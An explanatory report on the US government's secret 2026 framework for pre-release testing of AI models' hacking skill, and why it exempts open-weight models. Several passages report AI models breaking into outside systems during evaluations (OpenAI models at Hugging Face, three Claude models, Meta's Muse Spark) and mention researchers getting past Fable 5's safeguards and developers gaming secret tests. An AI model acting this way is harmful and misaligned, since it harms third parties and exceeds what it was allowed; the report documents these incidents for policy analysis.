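# The exemption of open-weight AI models from the US government's August 2026 testing framework

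## What is an open-weight model, and what testing did the US government set up?

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to design a voluntary programme in which the government would test the most capable AI models for hacking skill before their developers released them widely. On August 4 the White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. Open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that their makers do not offer for download. The government has not published the resulting framework, so outsiders know it only from press reports and the public executive order behind it.

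### Weights, and what a developer gives away with them

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through long chains of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text an enormous number of times, each time shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later training rewards useful answers and refusals of harmful requests. The model's abilities, including finding flaws in software, come from the final values of the weights.

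Publishing the weights means putting that file where others can download it, often on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Users need suitable hardware, which for the largest models means a server full of specialised chips. They can run the model offline without an account with the developer, and they can copy it, share it and train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs far less than the original training and can change what the model is good at or stop it from refusing requests. The developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, even if it later publishes a better version.

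Nextgov notes that people debating AI use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. In the stricter sense, an open-source model comes with its training code and data as well as its weights, so outsiders can study how it was made and in principle rebuild it. The developer of an open-weight model may keep the code and data private. Officials also use "open source" in the looser sense. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a security conference on August 4 that the administration wanted "U.S. open source" to become the world's preferred choice. He was discussing the same models that the White House was exempting that day. The exemption, as reported, depends only on the release of the weights, so a company can keep its training data secret and still qualify.

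With a closed model, the file stays on the developer's machines or those of a partner cloud company. Users send text to the model and get text back, so every request passes through systems that the developer runs. After release, the developer can therefore still watch how people use the model, change the filters around it, suspend an abusive customer's account, or withdraw the model.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used much of this control within about three weeks in June 2026. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes layers of safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. Staff also review patterns of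 past use for signs of abuse, and the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

On June 12, a government directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Amazon's cloud business said the same day that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. After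 the government gave its approval on June 26, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on July 1 it switched Fable 5 back on for the public. Users didn't have to install an update, and no one outside Anthropic kept a copy of the earlier version.

The developer of a closed model can also give some customers more access than others. Since October, Anthropic has offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access with fewer blocks (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Closed models can still be misused, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour at once. The company would still be able to respond when that happens. Of Fable 5's layers of protection, only the trained refusals are in the weights. The classifiers and logs run on company servers, so a download of the weights would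 not include them.

### Section 3 of the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Much of it deals with defending government networks and patching software. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the testing of models: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's signals-intelligence service), and the secretary of homeland security acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

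Section 3(a) calls for a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials must also set a threshold on those tests, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the War Department. The Commerce Department has a consulting role in designing the process but is not listed as having one in the decision. That is a little odd, since Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that had been testing commercial models until then. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the choice of an intelligence agency significant and noted that, because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model counts, and the public cannot comment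 on the criteria.

The definition is also narrow, because it covers only hacking. A model with alarming skill in biology but mediocre skill in breaking into computers would fall outside it. CAISI's own evaluations, though, also cover biological and chemical weapons.

Section 3(b) calls for the officials to design the framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. The developer can also give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's intellectual property and limit who may see the model. Finally, the developer can work with the government to choose trusted partners, which are organisations that receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

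In the White House text, those 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, and then the public, at a later date that Section 3 leaves open. Many reports wrongly place the 30 days just before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described a month of "pre-publication access", Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) wrote of "pre-release" access, and Nextgov wrote of testing before "wider release". If a developer gave its partners two months with a model, the government could have first seen it three months before the public did. If a developer had no partner stage, general release would be the only obvious end point for the 30 days, and these reports would be right in practice.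 Thirty days is a maximum, and earlier drafts had set 90.

Section 3(c) bars the use of Section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models. The White House repeated the point in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected, and that companies that stay out may come under informal pressure. The clause restricts only Section 3. Section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers unchanged, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

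Neither the order nor the fact sheet mentions open or closed models. The order's only criterion for coverage is cyber capability, so by its text alone, a downloadable model that crossed the threshold would be a covered frontier model, just as a closed one would. Section 3(c) comes closest to the subject, but it only rules out requiring a licence for "publication", which would include posting a model's weights. If the August 4 press accounts are right, the framework later introduced the distinction between open and closed models.

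### From April to July 2026

The administration initially had little interest in testing AI models. By most accounts, a single closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, changed its mind. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

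A month later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos and that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release, which is roughly what Section 3 provides. The order's trusted partners also look much like Glasswing's. This may not be a coincidence, since Anthropic wrote at the end of June that it had spent ten weeks working with the government as officials developed the order's approach.

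CAISI, meanwhile, was extending its own arrangements. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release, as set out in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had had such agreements since 2024, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that it could see what the model was capable of underneath. These agreements are separate from the June order and rest on the developers' consent. For an open-weight model CAISI can do without consent once the file is public. It assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the company released the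 weights on June 16, as recorded on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that carries the centre's new name. (The federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported.)

The June 12 directive, by contrast, was mandatory. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Commerce lifted the controls on June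 30.

Anthropic disputed the government's grounds for shutting off its model. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report, including several weaker Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it holds, the government had shut off a closed model over something that a model from a developer known for open weights could also do. The government cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded by sending a letter to the developer.

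Two AI companies disclosed security incidents in July, shortly before the framework was due. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release and has since deactivated. On July 30 Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April.

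All of these models were closed and were being tested without the filters that protect the public versions. The absence of open-weight models from these incidents does not show that they are safer. Anthropic discovered its incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs, and the two victims it had reached by then had noticed nothing. Someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware need not keep such records and has nobody to report to.

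Hugging Face's investigators used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, when responding to the attack on the company. They had tried commercial models first, but the filters on those could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker, according to the personal blog Notes by Lex. The investigators could use GLM-5.2 without going through a provider, and they worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

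## What did the White House tell AI companies on August 4, 2026?

The June order's 60-day deadline for designing the framework was Saturday, August 1. On Tuesday, August 4, officials described the framework to AI companies in closed meetings at the White House and told them that it would not cover open-weight models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) outlined the framework in the Wall Street Journal by that evening, and Axios, Politico and Bloomberg published accounts within about a day. Nearly everything in these reports, and in the few that followed, comes from unnamed sources.

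### The meeting, and the people who described it

The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted the session, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, whose article *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report and other American coverage. Nextgov reported that the office's head, Sean Cairncross, was speaking in Las Vegas that day.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives. In Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies". Two days later, another Fortune article, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right, because Axios wrote of plural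 "meetings" and some companies may have attended only part of the day. Companies that were not invited learned nothing officially.

Reporters also disagree about how senior the visitors were. Axios called the meetings staff-level and Politico described the visitors as staffers, while the Journal and the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, described them as executives. At least Nvidia seems to have sent staff. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seen Trump in person the week before.

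The reports rely on few identifiable sources. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy, to whom it granted anonymity. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* also relied on three. Axios' *Scoop* cited "multiple sources" briefed on the meetings for the definition of a covered model. The Journal and Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter and gave no number. These counts can't be added together, because one attendee could have spoken to every outlet. As few as three people could have supplied the whole story, though the true number is probably higher.

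The White House declined to comment to Axios. According to 观察者网, neither the White House nor OpenAI, Anthropic or Google commented to Bloomberg. Each of these newsrooms reported that open models are outside the framework, and none of the people they spoke to disputed it. The exclusion is therefore fairly certain, but the exact wording is much less certain, and several of the harder questions about the exemption depend on it.

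### The reported definition of a covered frontier model

According to Axios, whose version later accounts mostly follow, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. A model apparently has to meet all three conditions. The June order had only one condition, a score above some threshold on a classified test of hacking skill, so the closed-source requirement is new.

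Axios reported that the other two conditions have no clear definition, and Nolan's source confirmed this. Ramkumar's sources described the relevant capabilities as ones "in cybersecurity and hacking based on performance benchmarks", which closely resembles the order's classified test. "State-of-the-art" may therefore refer to a score that officials know and companies don't. However, the same sources expected the White House and the makers of closed models to interpret the term differently, which would be unlikely if officials had given the companies a number. Under Section 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but it could get an answer without learning the rule behind it.

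"State-of-the-art" is also a relative term, whereas the order's threshold could be fixed. Suppose the best model in August can break into a certain kind of network, and by the following spring the best models can do much more. A new model that only matches the August one would no longer be state of the art, although it could break into the same kind of network. A fixed threshold would still cover it. A moving standard has some merit, because defenders will by then have used the earlier models to find and repair some of the weaknesses, though not all of them.

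The phrase "national security risk" could include biological or chemical weapons, which the order's definition leaves out. The Journal and Politico both described a framework about cybersecurity, so the broader reading is probably wrong, but the published accounts do not exclude it.

If a covered model must be both state of the art and a risk, a model that has broken into a real company's systems can still fall outside the framework because its rivals are more capable. Ramkumar's sources thought that the framework would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose tools are among the most powerful available, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. In the same week, Nolan relayed a report in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. A contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the test so that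 the model could reach the internet, and the model found a flaw in an outside service, got in and made unauthorised changes.

Companies came away from the meeting unsure. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that nobody has a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". Two people familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance. Others defended the vagueness, saying the framework would change with the technology.

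### The clause on released models

The framework also contains a clause that Axios paraphrased as saying that nothing in the document should be interpreted as restricting open models once their developers have released them. Open models are exempt because the definition excludes them, not because of this clause. If the definition covered them, the government could ask to test an open model before release even with this clause in place. The clause would only stop anyone from using the framework as grounds for limiting who may download or run the model after its release.

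As paraphrased, the clause is also limited to how people read the framework, much as Section 3(c) of the order limits only Section 3. It would not prevent an agency from restricting an open model under another law. Joseph Hoefer of the Washington firm Monument Advocacy made a similar distinction in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said that officials were still negotiating separately over whether to restrict the use of Chinese models.

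### What companies would do under the framework

Axios reported that a covered model would be kept in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and no single office would be in charge. In its earlier report on the decision to keep the text private, Axios also expected rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, nondisclosure and insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses the model.

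Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, and pointed out that earlier proposals had often ignored what companies do with their models before release. This was topical because an unreleased OpenAI prototype had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face the month before. But a complete lock-out seems unlikely, because a developer about to launch a model has bugs to fix and safety tests to finish, and it could hardly do this work if its engineers lost access for a month. The reported wording would fit a rule limiting access to a short list of authorised staff just as well.

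Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A nearly finished model better represents what the public will get, including its safeguards, but it leaves the developer less time to act on what reviewers find. If companies follow this advice, the review will take place closer to launch than the order's text suggests, since the order puts it before the trusted-partner stage. Officials did not make clear who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the British government did not reply.

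Some companies were already doing much of this. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, Forlini wrote, and Google said on July 21 it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The companies at the August 4 meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan.

The arrangement is voluntary. The Journal wrote that makers of covered models "would have to voluntarily submit" them, a contradiction that probably describes the situation fairly. Industry executives have said that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. The exemption therefore frees open-weight developers from an expectation more than a legal duty. The government will not ask for their models, and they can publish them unreviewed without offending anyone.

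The reports do not make clear whether such a company could have a review if it wanted one. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit their models, or what a submission would mean in practice. CAISI's separate testing agreements might give them another route to testing.

### American open models or Chinese ones?

News reports differed on whose open-weight models the White House had exempted. According to the Journal, the guidelines "exempt open models made by U.S. companies". *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, repeated this, as did *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), from China's state news agency. Bloomberg instead reported that the White House had told American companies that their Chinese competitors' open-weight models would not face government testing. In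 Hong Kong, The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* carried that version.

The Journal and Bloomberg reports are compatible because they describe different consequences of the same definition. According to Ramkumar's article, only makers of "closed, proprietary U.S. models" with state-of-the-art hacking skill are to submit them. Nvidia's Nemotron is American but not closed, and Kimi K3 is neither, so both fall outside the framework.

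The most natural reading of the definition is that it excludes both American and Chinese open models, so either headline is misleading on its own. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, read the exclusion this way, naming Meta and the start-up Reflection AI on the American side. Readers of the Journal's headline might infer that only American companies are exempt and that Chinese open models do face testing, while readers of Bloomberg's might infer that Washington had granted China a favour that it withheld from its own industry.

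It is unclear whether the word "American" appears in the framework. The Journal's account of the definition includes it, and Dahlkamp and colleagues described a focus on the top products of US developers, but the three conditions that Axios reported do not mention nationality. Perhaps Axios' sources left it out as obvious, or the Journal's sources were describing whom the framework would reach in practice. The wording might matter for closed Chinese models, but it makes no difference for open models, which fail the first condition wherever they come from.

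### Seven cases

The table applies the reported definition to particular models. "Reported" means a journalist's sources described the case or something very close to it, and "inferred" means the answer follows from the definition.

| Model | Does the framework cover it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A leading closed US model | Yes | Reported: Ramkumar's sources expect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part |
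| Nvidia's Nemotron | No | Reported: Ramkumar names Nvidia among the developers of exempt models |
| Meta's Llama | No | Inferred from the exclusion of open models; MacCarthy agrees |
| A closed Meta model below the frontier | Probably not | Reported as a possibility: Meta "might not have to" submit, according to Ramkumar's sources |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | No | Reported: Bloomberg's account, as relayed by The Standard, takes in Chinese open-weight models generally |
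| A Chinese model offered only as a service | Probably not | Inferred from the Journal's definition; unknown if the text has no nationality condition |
| A closed US model whose developer later publishes the weights | Unknown | Perhaps covered until publication; no outlet has reported a rule |

The exemption applies to individual models, so one developer can have both exempt and non-exempt models. OpenAI mainly sells access to closed models but has also released some open-weight ones. Meta is in the table twice because it also has both kinds. When the Journal's sources said that Meta might not have to submit its models, they must have meant its closed ones, because the open ones are exempt however capable they become.

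If the framework has no nationality condition, a sufficiently capable closed Chinese model would meet the definition, and its developer could in theory send it to the NSA for a month. No Chinese company is likely to do so. The framework depends on companies that want the US government's favor, a source told Axios, and "China doesn't care about that."

The last row is the difficult one because the framework provides for testing before release, and a model becomes open only through release. Until then, every model is closed because its weights are on the developer's machines, so officials have to rely on the developer's stated plans to decide whether a forthcoming model is exempt.

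The timing of this decision matters because a company can release a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. For those eleven days, people could use the model only through a service, as they use Claude or ChatGPT. If an American company did the same with a frontier model, officials would ask to test it first if they judged it by its status on launch day, but not if they judged it by the company's plans. If the company had no plans to publish the weights at launch but decided to a year later, the model would presumably have been reviewed as a closed one. It is unknown whether officials could ask for another review before the weights were published, after which the filters on the company's servers would no longer protect anyone.

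A company might find the ambiguity useful. Skipping the review with a closed model carries the risk that the industry executives described, but a company that announced it would release the weights later might avoid the review without causing offence. No company is known to have tried this. The framework may address such a case, but outsiders cannot check.

### Why the text is secret

Three people told Axios on the day of the meeting that the administration had decided not to publish the framework. The June order partly justified this decision, since it provides for classifying the process that tests a model's hacking skill. It does not require officials to publish or withhold the rest.

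Mitchell reported two defences of the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document is still evolving, but did not attribute them to a named official. Forlini found the motive unclear and mentioned another possibility, that the administration did not want comments from outside researchers.

The national security argument for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn from a list of the tasks which attacks worry the NSA. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the program. It is hard to see what an adversary would gain from knowing that open models are exempt or that reviewers keep access logs, and newspapers printed both facts within a day or so. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell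 that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

Other critics, from both parties, had different objections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected that the rules were both secret and voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared a de facto licensing system and thought the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had produced. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, argued that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the tech companies know what they are. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency to do this work openly and has co-sponsored a bill for that purpose, the FRONTIER Act.

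Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text. He argued that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the other agencies involved cannot claim executive privilege, and that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records." He was assuming that the framework is final. The Journal described it as complete, and the newsletter Tech Brew called it finalised. But Forlini wrote that companies had reviewed a "current draft" and that people at the meeting had suggested holding another event. Forlini could not establish whether more work remained. According to Mitchell, officials had also told the companies that they were considering adding open models to the framework.

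## Does the exemption still stand?

Nobody outside the process can be certain whether the exemption still applied in early December 2026. The last clear accounts date from August, when the framework excluded open models but the White House was reportedly preparing to include the strongest ones. The government has since refused to release the text, so officials could have made that change or dropped the idea without outsiders knowing.

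### Early signs of a change

Officials described the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August 4 meeting, they told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal the next day. The Wall Street Journal similarly reported, according to 新华网's summary, that open models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. The two reports may rely on some of the same sources, but neither suggests that officials had promised open-weight developers a lasting exemption.

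A week later, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the voluntary testing and could include them once they reached "frontier-level capabilities", according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026), which relayed the WIRED article. PYMNTS, a trade site for the payments industry, thought this would "reverse, or at least soften" what officials had told companies earlier in the month. Nobody has reported the details that would determine which.

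### What the change would amount to

WIRED's report implies that officials would extend the framework to open models, at least those at the frontier. Under the August version, a lab could in theory release the weights of the world's most capable hacking model and still not be covered. After the change, an open model would be exempt only while it trailed the best closed models.

How much difference this makes depends on what officials mean by the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that the best open models stay six months behind the best closed ones. If the frontier is whatever the best models can do at the time, open models never reach it, and the exemption continues indefinitely, however capable they become. If the frontier is instead a fixed score, set at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, open models would pass it in October. The government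 would then ask to see every later open model that was at least as capable.

The June order's threshold could be a fixed score, but "state-of-the-art" in the August definition suggests one that rises as the best models improve. If so, officials could formally add open models to the framework without ever having to review one.

The reported wording is also unclear about timing. Officials might apply the condition model by model and ask to test the first open model at the frontier before its developer published it. Or they might amend the framework only after an open model had reached the frontier. By then people would have downloaded that model, and testing would begin with its successors.

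Either version would make more work for open-weight developers. Under a blanket exemption, a developer that plans to publish its weights doesn't need to know where the threshold lies. If the exemption is conditional, the developer needs to know before publishing, and the threshold is secret. It could ask the government, as Section 3(b) of the June order allows, but this is presumably easier for a company that officials already invite to meetings.

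The change would, however, settle the unclear case of a company that launches a closed model and plans to publish the weights later. If open and closed frontier models faced the same review, the company's plans would no longer determine whether officials asked to see the model.

### Attempts to obtain the text

Publishing the framework would answer most of these questions. Sam Hammond had requested it by August 5 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and allows agencies to refuse only on grounds listed in the law. On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) sent its own requests for the complete text, which led to a lawsuit.

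Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argued that the administration had set up the review without legal authority and was now choosing which companies could release their products. That goes further than the reported terms, under which companies take part voluntarily, but the group plainly doubted that participation was voluntary in practice, calling the arrangement a "so-called voluntary framework".

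The group also sought an injunction to stop the agencies from withholding unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The White House said that national security tests could contain classified information. TechRadar also quoted it as saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which implies that parts of the arrangement are not classified.

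Eight days after the lawsuit, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, noting that the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right to consumer groups such as Public Citizen. The coalition accepted that officials might have good reason to withhold some portions, but it wanted to see the standards, the requirements, and how the review is organised and run.

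The coalition also argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument, and Gold reported that the administration had generally left such companies out of its conversations. Secrecy could matter even to developers whose models are exempt. If the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, an open-weight lab with an ambitious model needs to know the standard as much as OpenAI does, and is less likely to have heard it described. The coalition took no position on whether the framework should cover open models.

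In September, the government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, reported the release on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, which he subtitled "Very partly" (Marcus, 2026). The pages cannot have included the framework's text in readable form, because the government was still withholding it six weeks later.

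On the day of Marcus's post, the two sides filed a joint court report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents naming the trusted partners, records of the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

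The refusal came with an index describing each record, and this index is the best documentary evidence about the framework so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized it. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. It is almost certainly the text that officials described to companies four days later. Seven pages leave little room for detailed definitions, so the companies' complaints about vagueness may have been fair.

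For the legal authority, the government pointed to one record, a draft executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the June order. The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, identifying trusted partners that could receive a covered model before its release. The government withheld these partly because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This suggests that labs propose partners from among their customers and officials approve them. The August press accounts had not explained this process.

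These messages date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The earliest message may be about Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government allowed a group of US organisations to use again on June 26.

The government withheld the framework itself, saying that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier remark about unclassified material, and newspapers had printed some of the main terms in August without any reported harm. The government also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and a provision of the records act that protects presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

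Hammond had argued in August that the cyber director's office could not claim executive privilege over a final decision. The provision on presidential communications and deliberations is close to such a claim, so the government evidently disagrees with at least part of that argument. Which of the two protections it means also matters for the exemption. The protection for deliberations generally covers documents that come before a decision, not the decision itself. If the government relies on it for the July 31 text, it is in effect arguing that the framework was not yet final, which would fit what officials told companies about the document continuing to change. If it relies only on the protection for presidential communications, the text could be final and still secret. By November 6 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments.

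### Evidence from September to November

There is much less evidence about the exemption itself after August. On September 2, Protect Democracy still described the framework as covering models "that don't release their code to the public", a loose description of closed models. But the group had not seen the text and was probably relying on the August press reports. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

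*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article published on October 13 in the legal publication Lawfare, listed several unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House had probably not publicly announced by then that open models were now included, because that would have answered part of the question about coverage. It could still have told companies privately, as it did with the original exemption.

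The October 30 index does not show whether officials revised the framework after July 31. It lists the July 31 version and no later one, but Protect Democracy had asked for the text that officials reportedly completed by August 1, so the government would have had no reason to list a version from September. The messages about trusted partners do not show this either, because the public descriptions leave out which labs and models they concern. A statement from an open-weight developer that it had given the government a model before publishing the weights would be far stronger evidence of a change.

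Officials were still rearranging the government's testing work in November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on November 8, reported that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre formerly called CAISI, had started reporting informally to a White House office, and it raised concerns about the centre's independence. This could matter for a conditional exemption, because the centre's tests of published open models are one way the White House can learn that such models have reached the frontier. The new reporting line might make an extension easier to carry out, but it is not evidence that officials have decided on one.

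## Why were open-weight models left out?

The White House has given no public reason for leaving open-weight models out of the framework. A senior executive at one of the companies that officials briefed said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. But officials have talked a good deal about open models in general, and companies lobbied them hard on the subject in the weeks before the August 4 meeting. Most explanations of the exemption are inferred from these remarks and this lobbying.

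### What officials have said about open models

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at the Black Hat security conference on August 4 that the administration was "extremely interested" in building up US open source. He was speaking with Misha Laskin, chief executive of Reflection AI. According to Nextgov, Cairncross called open source a "vital" part of the American AI ecosystem because it serves start-ups and developers who might otherwise lack access to the most advanced systems. He also argued against conventional regulation, which he said would "strangle growth" and be obsolete 48 hours after it was completed. He preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government share information and respond quickly to problems.

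The argument about regulation can't explain the exemption. If rules go out of date in two days, that is true for closed models too, and the framework is voluntary anyway. The praise for open models is more informative, since an official who wants the whole world to adopt American open models has a reason not to delay them with a month's review. But Cairncross did not make that connection in the remarks Nextgov reported.

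In July, Cairncross told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor. But he had just mentioned the "open-source scanning" in the June order, so he may have been thinking of ordinary software as much as AI models.

The administration supported open models before the framework existed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called open-source and open-weight models vital for innovation, academic research and secure adoption of AI, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. Open models can help with security because a hospital or a ministry can run them on its own machines, without sending sensitive data to a provider. The plan also described leading American open models as strategically valuable because they could become standards around the world. The same plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China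 for Communist Party narratives and censorship. The administration evidently thought it could promote open models while testing some of them, although for Chinese models that generally means testing after publication.

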